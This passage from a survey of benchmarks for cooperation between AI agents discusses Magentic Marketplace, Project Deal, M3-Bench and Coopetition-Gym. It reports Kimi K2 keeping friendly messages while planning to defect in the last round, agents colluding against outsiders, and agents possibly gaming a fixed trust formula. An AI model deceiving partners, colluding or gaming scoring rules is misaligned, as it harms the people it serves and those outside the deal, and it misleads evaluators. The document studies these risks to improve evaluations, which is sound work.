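Comparisons like this require a market that researchers can control and run again. Microsoft built *Magentic Marketplace*, an open-source simulation, for this purpose. Each customer has an agent that searches for suitable businesses, exchanges messages with their agents and places an order with one of them. The software centrally handles the catalogues, search, messages and simulated payments, so researchers can swap one language model for another without changing the rest of the market. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), the accompanying paper, argues that earlier studies concentrated on single agents and isolated transactions. A two-sided market also lets researchers measure harm to outsiders, since the customers have their own agents and outcomes. Researchers could, for example, give Bill and Rose's agents a private channel in some runs and not in others, and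 compare what the customers pay.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bargained with one another over small items. One buyer offered 3 dollars for 19 ping-pong balls and said in the same message that its user had allowed it to spend anything under 5 dollars. A profit-seeking seller could have used this limit to ask for more.

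## What a good test of cooperation needs

Dafoe and colleagues called for training environments in which cooperative skill is crucial to success, non-trivial, learnable and measurable. They didn't develop these four requirements, but the cases so far show how an environment can fail each one.

A test measures cooperative skill only if agents that lack it do badly. Cicero could win at Diplomacy without negotiating especially well, and a random agent could beat trained ones in some of Melting Pot's kitchen environments. Designers can check for this problem in advance by entering a few scripted players, such as one that always defects and one that moves at random. If any of them finishes near the top, the test rewards something other than cooperation.

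A task is trivial if any agent that can compare two payoffs will cooperate, as happens under a well-designed contract. Honesty is likewise trivial when all the players receive the same score.

Test designers can easily overlook whether agents can learn to cooperate in their environment. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, independent learners failed to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma even though cooperation was an equilibrium. Designers should therefore find at least one training method that produces cooperation in their environment. Otherwise, a low score may mean only that the task is impossible or the training method is poor.

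Cooperation is often harder to measure in more realistic tests. Claims about the hands in Trust-and-Split are easy to check, but the promises Diplomacy players make in ordinary language are not.

### The environments side by side

| Environment | Conflict of interest | Private information | Free messages | Binding commitments | Partners | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi | None | Cards | No | No | Copies, other agents, people | Team points |
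| Overcooked | None | None | No | No | Copies, imitated humans, people | Team deliveries |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Defecting gains 1 a round | None | Usually no | No | Copies, other strategies | Own points |
| Harvest and Cleanup | Shared resource | None about payoffs | No | Only with added contracts | Agents trained together | Group's return |
| Trust-and-Split | Division of coins | Hands | Yes | No | Copies, agents trained by other methods | Own points |
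| Diplomacy | Only one outright winner | Plans | Yes | Only with added pacts | People, other programs | Wins or territory |
| CoopEval | Four social dilemmas | None about payoffs | No | Contracts and mediators | Six language models | Own points |
| Melting Pot | Mostly mixed | Varies by game | No | No | Unfamiliar bots | Tested agents' return |
| Concordia contest | Mixed | Life stories, price limits | Yes | Few | Unfamiliar agents | Tested agents' return |
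| Vending-Bench Arena | Rival sellers | Suppliers and costs | Yes | No | Other language models | Final balance |

An agent can gain by lying about a fact only if the players' interests conflict, the fact is private and the players can talk. Trust-and-Split, the Concordia contest and Vending-Bench Arena meet all three conditions. In Diplomacy the players can see the whole board, so they can hide only their plans.

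The last column shows that these scores cover one agent or, at most, the group of players. They all leave out the payoffs of outsiders, such as the vending machines' customers.

### Why one score is not enough

Suppose each of three strategies plays ten rounds of Bill and Rose's game with each of the others and ten with a copy of itself. In each cell, the payoff of the strategy named on the left comes first.

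| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Mean own payoff | Mean joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 20, 20 | 0, 30 | 20, 20 | 13.3 | 36.7 |
| **Always defect** | 30, 0 | 10, 10 | 12, 9 | 17.3 | 23.7 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 20, 20 | 9, 12 | 20, 20 | 16.3 | 33.7 |

The defector wins if agents are scored on their own payoff, and it gets 30 of its 52 points from the unconditional cooperator, which never retaliates. Scoring on joint payoff makes the unconditional cooperator the winner, and its score includes even the 30 points that the defector takes from it.

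Removing the unconditional cooperator from the pool of partners, but keeping it among the agents under test, changes the mean own payoffs to 10 for always cooperating, 11 for always defecting and 14.5 for tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat now scores highest, although no agent has changed its behaviour.

More generally, let c, d and t be the shares of unconditional cooperators, defectors and tit-for-tat players among the partners. The defector averages 30c + 10d + 12t, and tit-for-tat averages 20c + 9d + 20t. The defector therefore comes out ahead whenever

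10c + d > 8t.

The choice of partners can determine which strategy wins. Ranking strategies by joint payoff avoids this particular reversal, since always cooperating comes first with either pool of partners. But it does so only because the joint payoff ignores how the points are divided between the players.

A test that scored only safety, meaning an agent's worst-case payoff, would again favour the defector. Over ten rounds, always defecting guarantees at least 10 points, while tit-for-tat can end up with 9 and always cooperating with 0. Tit-for-tat comes close to the best on both safety and joint payoff, but a test shows this only if it reports the two separately.

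### Seven measures

The cases suggest a set of measures that together cover what a single score leaves out.

| Measure | What it shows | What researchers need to record |
|---|---|---|
| Joint payoff | How much of the possible mutual gain the players secure | Every player's payoff, and the payoffs from full cooperation and universal defection |
| Exploitability | How much a selfish partner can take | Payoffs against partners that try to exploit the agent, and how long those partners trained |
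| Cross-play | Whether cooperation survives separate training | The result of every pairing, and how each agent was trained |
| Adaptation to a new partner | How soon the agent adjusts its behaviour | Payoffs round by round, and when the partner changed |
| Rate of false statements | How often the agent misstates facts it knows | All messages, what the speaker knew, and the number of claims open to checking |
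| Rate of broken promises | How often others can rely on its word | Each promise with its conditions and deadline, the speaker's plan at the time, the later action and the victim's loss |
| Harm to outsiders | Whether the players gain at others' expense | The payoffs of everyone affected, with and without communication between the players |

A joint payoff makes sense only if a point is worth about the same to each player. If it isn't, researchers can count how often the players missed a Pareto improvement, a change that would have made at least one player better off and none worse off.

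In the most demanding test of exploitability so far, Piche and colleagues trained a new agent against a frozen one. A failed attack is evidence only about attacks of the same kind and length, so researchers should report how the attacker was trained.

Cross-play results should report the score for every pairing, not just the average, so readers can recalculate the ranking for a different mix of partners. Melting Pot's resident and visitor modes vary how many players are unfamiliar.

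Adaptation can be measured by how far an agent falls short of the most it could have earned from each partner, but this gives a better description of who adjusts if it counts only the partners that defect or retaliate. Over ten rounds, the most an agent can earn is 30 points from an unconditional cooperator, 10 from a defector and 21 from tit-for-tat, by cooperating nine times and defecting in the last round. Against these partners, in that order, always defecting falls short by 0, 0 and 9 points, or 9 in total. Tit-for-tat falls short by 10, 1 and 1, or 12 in total. Counting all three partners therefore ranks the defector as more adaptive, because 10 points of tit-for-tat's shortfall come from not exploiting the cooperator. Without the cooperator, the shortfalls are 9 for always defecting, 2 for tit-for-tat and 11 for always cooperating.

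Rates of lying and promise-breaking depend on what researchers divide by. An agent can lower its lies per message by adding small talk, so researchers should divide by the number of claims that someone could check. They should also report the harm to the victim, because an agent that rarely breaks its promises, like the patient deviator in Diplomacy, can still do a lot of harm.

To measure harm to outsiders, researchers need comparison runs in which the players cannot communicate, like those suggested for the vending machines.

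### M3-Bench: reasons and messages as well as actions

In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to record more of what lies behind an agent's choices. Their benchmark has 24 games on four levels: single encounters between two players, repeated encounters, group dilemmas, and games with hidden information such as poker. They tested 11 language models and 50 people, with and without communication.

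On each turn, a model gives an action, a short explanation of it and, where the rules allow, a message. A fixed formula scores the actions. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, scores the explanations and messages, and sorts each message into one of 15 categories, such as promise, threat or deception.

In one game of the prisoner's dilemma, Kimi K2 Thinking cooperated with GPT-5.1 for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, which both knew to be the last. The judge rated the self-interest in Kimi's explanations at 34 out of 100 in the first three rounds, 63 in the next six and 94 in the last. Its messages stayed friendly, but the commitments in them weakened. This is one selected game, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its decision. Still, someone who saw only Kimi's actions would have judged it reliably cooperative until the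 final round.

Their main result is that models built for long reasoning explain themselves well but communicate poorly. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 97 for its explanations and 72 for its messages. In a three-card version of poker, it scored 94 and 50. The low communication score in poker is little evidence of a weakness in cooperation, however, because the two players' interests are completely opposed.

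Xie and colleagues also report that people were more consistent than models across actions, explanations and messages. This was true in poker, but in the repeated dilemma four of the models were more consistent than the human players. They measure consistency by how close the three scores are to one another. Close scores don't mean that an agent's actions match its words, because an agent that is equally mediocre at all three would appear perfectly consistent.

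A separate formula does compare promises with actions:

1 − (broken promises)/(promises made, or 1 if there were none).

An agent that never promises anything gets a perfect 1, so the formula rewards evasiveness.

The action scores reflect a view of good behaviour that is sometimes hard to defend. In the repeated dilemma, the score is the average of six indicators: cooperation, retaliation, forgiveness, payoff, not defecting near the end and not switching often between moves. Random play scored 50 and always defecting scored 47. An agent that cooperated in every round with a constant defector would earn nothing, yet get full marks on three of the six indicators. In an auction where bidders can talk beforehand, the formula deducts points for collusion but adds points if the cartel holds together. The seller, who bears the cost of a cartel, is not one of the players.

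### Threats to validity

M3-Bench gives each model the name of the game it is playing. Language models are trained on many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, so a model may repeat a familiar answer without working out the situation. Neutral labels such as A and B, which Piche and colleagues used, help only if the model does not recognise the payoffs. A stronger test could make the familiar answer wrong, for example by keeping the story of the two prisoners but paying 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever the other player does. A model that still defects has probably answered from memory.

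*Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) ran something like the opposite check by accident. Groups of four agents drew materials from what the instructions described as a shared stock. In one version, each agent started with a reserve of 50. In each of eight periods, it added whatever it drew to the reserve and lost 20, and it dropped out if the reserve ran out. To survive all eight periods, it had to draw an average of at least (8 × 20 − 50)/8 = 13.75 per period.

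The software granted every request in full, so one agent's large requests could not hurt another. The experiment had 540 agents, and none of those that completed a questionnaire afterwards said it would always take the maximum. Depending on the model, 22% to 32% of the agents with a reserve went broke.

Downes and colleagues suggest that the agents followed the cooperative script in the description and ignored the payoffs. They concede that their environment contained no real dilemma and that other explanations are possible. The agents had mainly the description to guide them, so some restraint was reasonable, but their failure to cover a known cost is harder to explain. Designers can avoid building an environment without a real dilemma by using scripted players to check that a defector earns more than a cooperator and that defection leaves its partners worse off.

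Small differences in wording can also change the results, as the two very different Hanabi scores for DeepSeek R1 suggest. Downes and colleagues used only one randomness setting and did not vary the order of their prompts. A more careful test would reword the instructions, swap the labels and the order of the options, and report how much the scores differed.

Formatting errors can look like poor judgement. In M3-Bench, an invalid action reduces the whole game's score to zero. A model that would otherwise score 95, but has a 2% chance of writing an unreadable action in each of ten rounds, would average about 78 because about 18% of its games would contain at least one such action. Researchers should count unreadable replies separately, because a model that cannot follow a template needs a different remedy from one that betrays its partners.

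Language models that act as judges can also misclassify promises, which can inflate the estimated rate of broken ones. If 2% of promises are broken, and a judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the kept ones, it will flag 1.8% + 4.9% = 6.7% of all promises. Only about a quarter of the flags will be correct, and the estimated rate will be more than three times the true one. Two agents that break promises equally often could also get different estimates because the judge misreads one of them more often.

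In M3-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 was both a judge and a contestant, and it had the highest average score for messages on all four levels. Xie and colleagues report that their main findings held with another judge and that they found no significant favouritism. They also compared the judge with three human experts on 200 games and describe the agreement as strong, but they give no figure for it, so readers cannot estimate how many of the judge's labels are wrong.

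A test's instructions can determine the result before play begins. M3-Bench tells models to maximise their own total payoff, but deducts points if they defect near the end of the repeated dilemma. A model that follows its instructions by defecting in the last round therefore loses points. Telling models to be fair would create the opposite problem, because obedience would then look like a cooperative disposition.

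The instructions given to an agent should depend on what the test is for. Researchers can test whether an agent is able to cooperate for its own benefit by telling it to maximise its payoff and scoring that payoff. They need an ordinary task that neither requires nor forbids selfishness to find out what the agent is inclined to do.

### Coopetition-Gym: trust as a rule of the game

*Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) avoids these difficulties with language by leaving language out. Its name comes from "coopetition", a business term for firms cooperating and competing at the same time. In each of its 20 environments, two to six agents repeatedly choose how much to cooperate, expressed as a single number.

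The environments keep the game's payoffs separate from the training reward, so researchers can change what agents are trained to pursue without changing the rules. They can reward each agent for its own payoff, for the group's average, or for its own payoff plus a weighted share of its partners' payoffs. The package also includes 101 fixed strategies, from no cooperation to full cooperation, so researchers can check whether a trained agent does better than one that never reacts to other agents.

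The weighted reward can remove the conflict it is supposed to represent. In a model of Samsung and Sony's joint venture to make liquid-crystal displays, Samsung gives Sony's payoff a weight of 0.64, and Sony gives Samsung's a weight of 0.86. Pant and Yu present these weights as measures of how much each firm depends on the other. Both are above 1/2, the weight at which cooperation becomes dominant in Bill and Rose's game, so agents with these weights would cooperate in that game without needing to trust each other.

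Some of the environments have trust built in, as a number T between 0 and 1 that affects the payoffs. Let s be the strength of the partner's latest signal, from 0 for its usual level of cooperation to nearly 1 for a large change. If the partner cooperates more than usual, trust rises by

0.10 × s × (1 − T).

If it cooperates less than usual, trust falls by

0.30 × s × T.

The second rate is three times the first, but the actual difference depends on how much trust there is to lose.

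| Trust before | After one cooperative signal | After one defection | Cooperative signals needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 13 |

An agent has a lot to lose by betraying a close partner, but little left to lose if nobody trusts it. This gives agents a reason to protect a good relationship even if their partners do not retaliate.

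Pant and Yu trained 16 learning algorithms in every environment under each kind of reward, repeating each run with seven random starting points. They then tested how the trained agents responded to different levels of cooperation and to partners that changed their behavior. The algorithms differed most in the trust environments. Some algorithms became unstable early in training when there were many agents, so poor cooperation in those cases may be due to a failure to learn rather than to the incentives.

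Four environments imitate documented business relationships. Analysts scored each simulation's match to the historical record at between 82% and 98%. But Pant and Yu had set the parameters from the same cases, so a close match is weak evidence that the model would predict a new case. They also describe each case as one path among many.

The environments are simple, which makes them easy to analyse but limits what they can test. Agents that choose only a level of cooperation cannot lie about a fact or break a spoken promise. They also don't have to judge whether a partner deserves trust, because the software calculates trust with a fixed formula. An agent could do well by learning how that formula responds to its actions. Changing the two rates between training and testing would show whether it had learned to maintain a partner's trust more generally.
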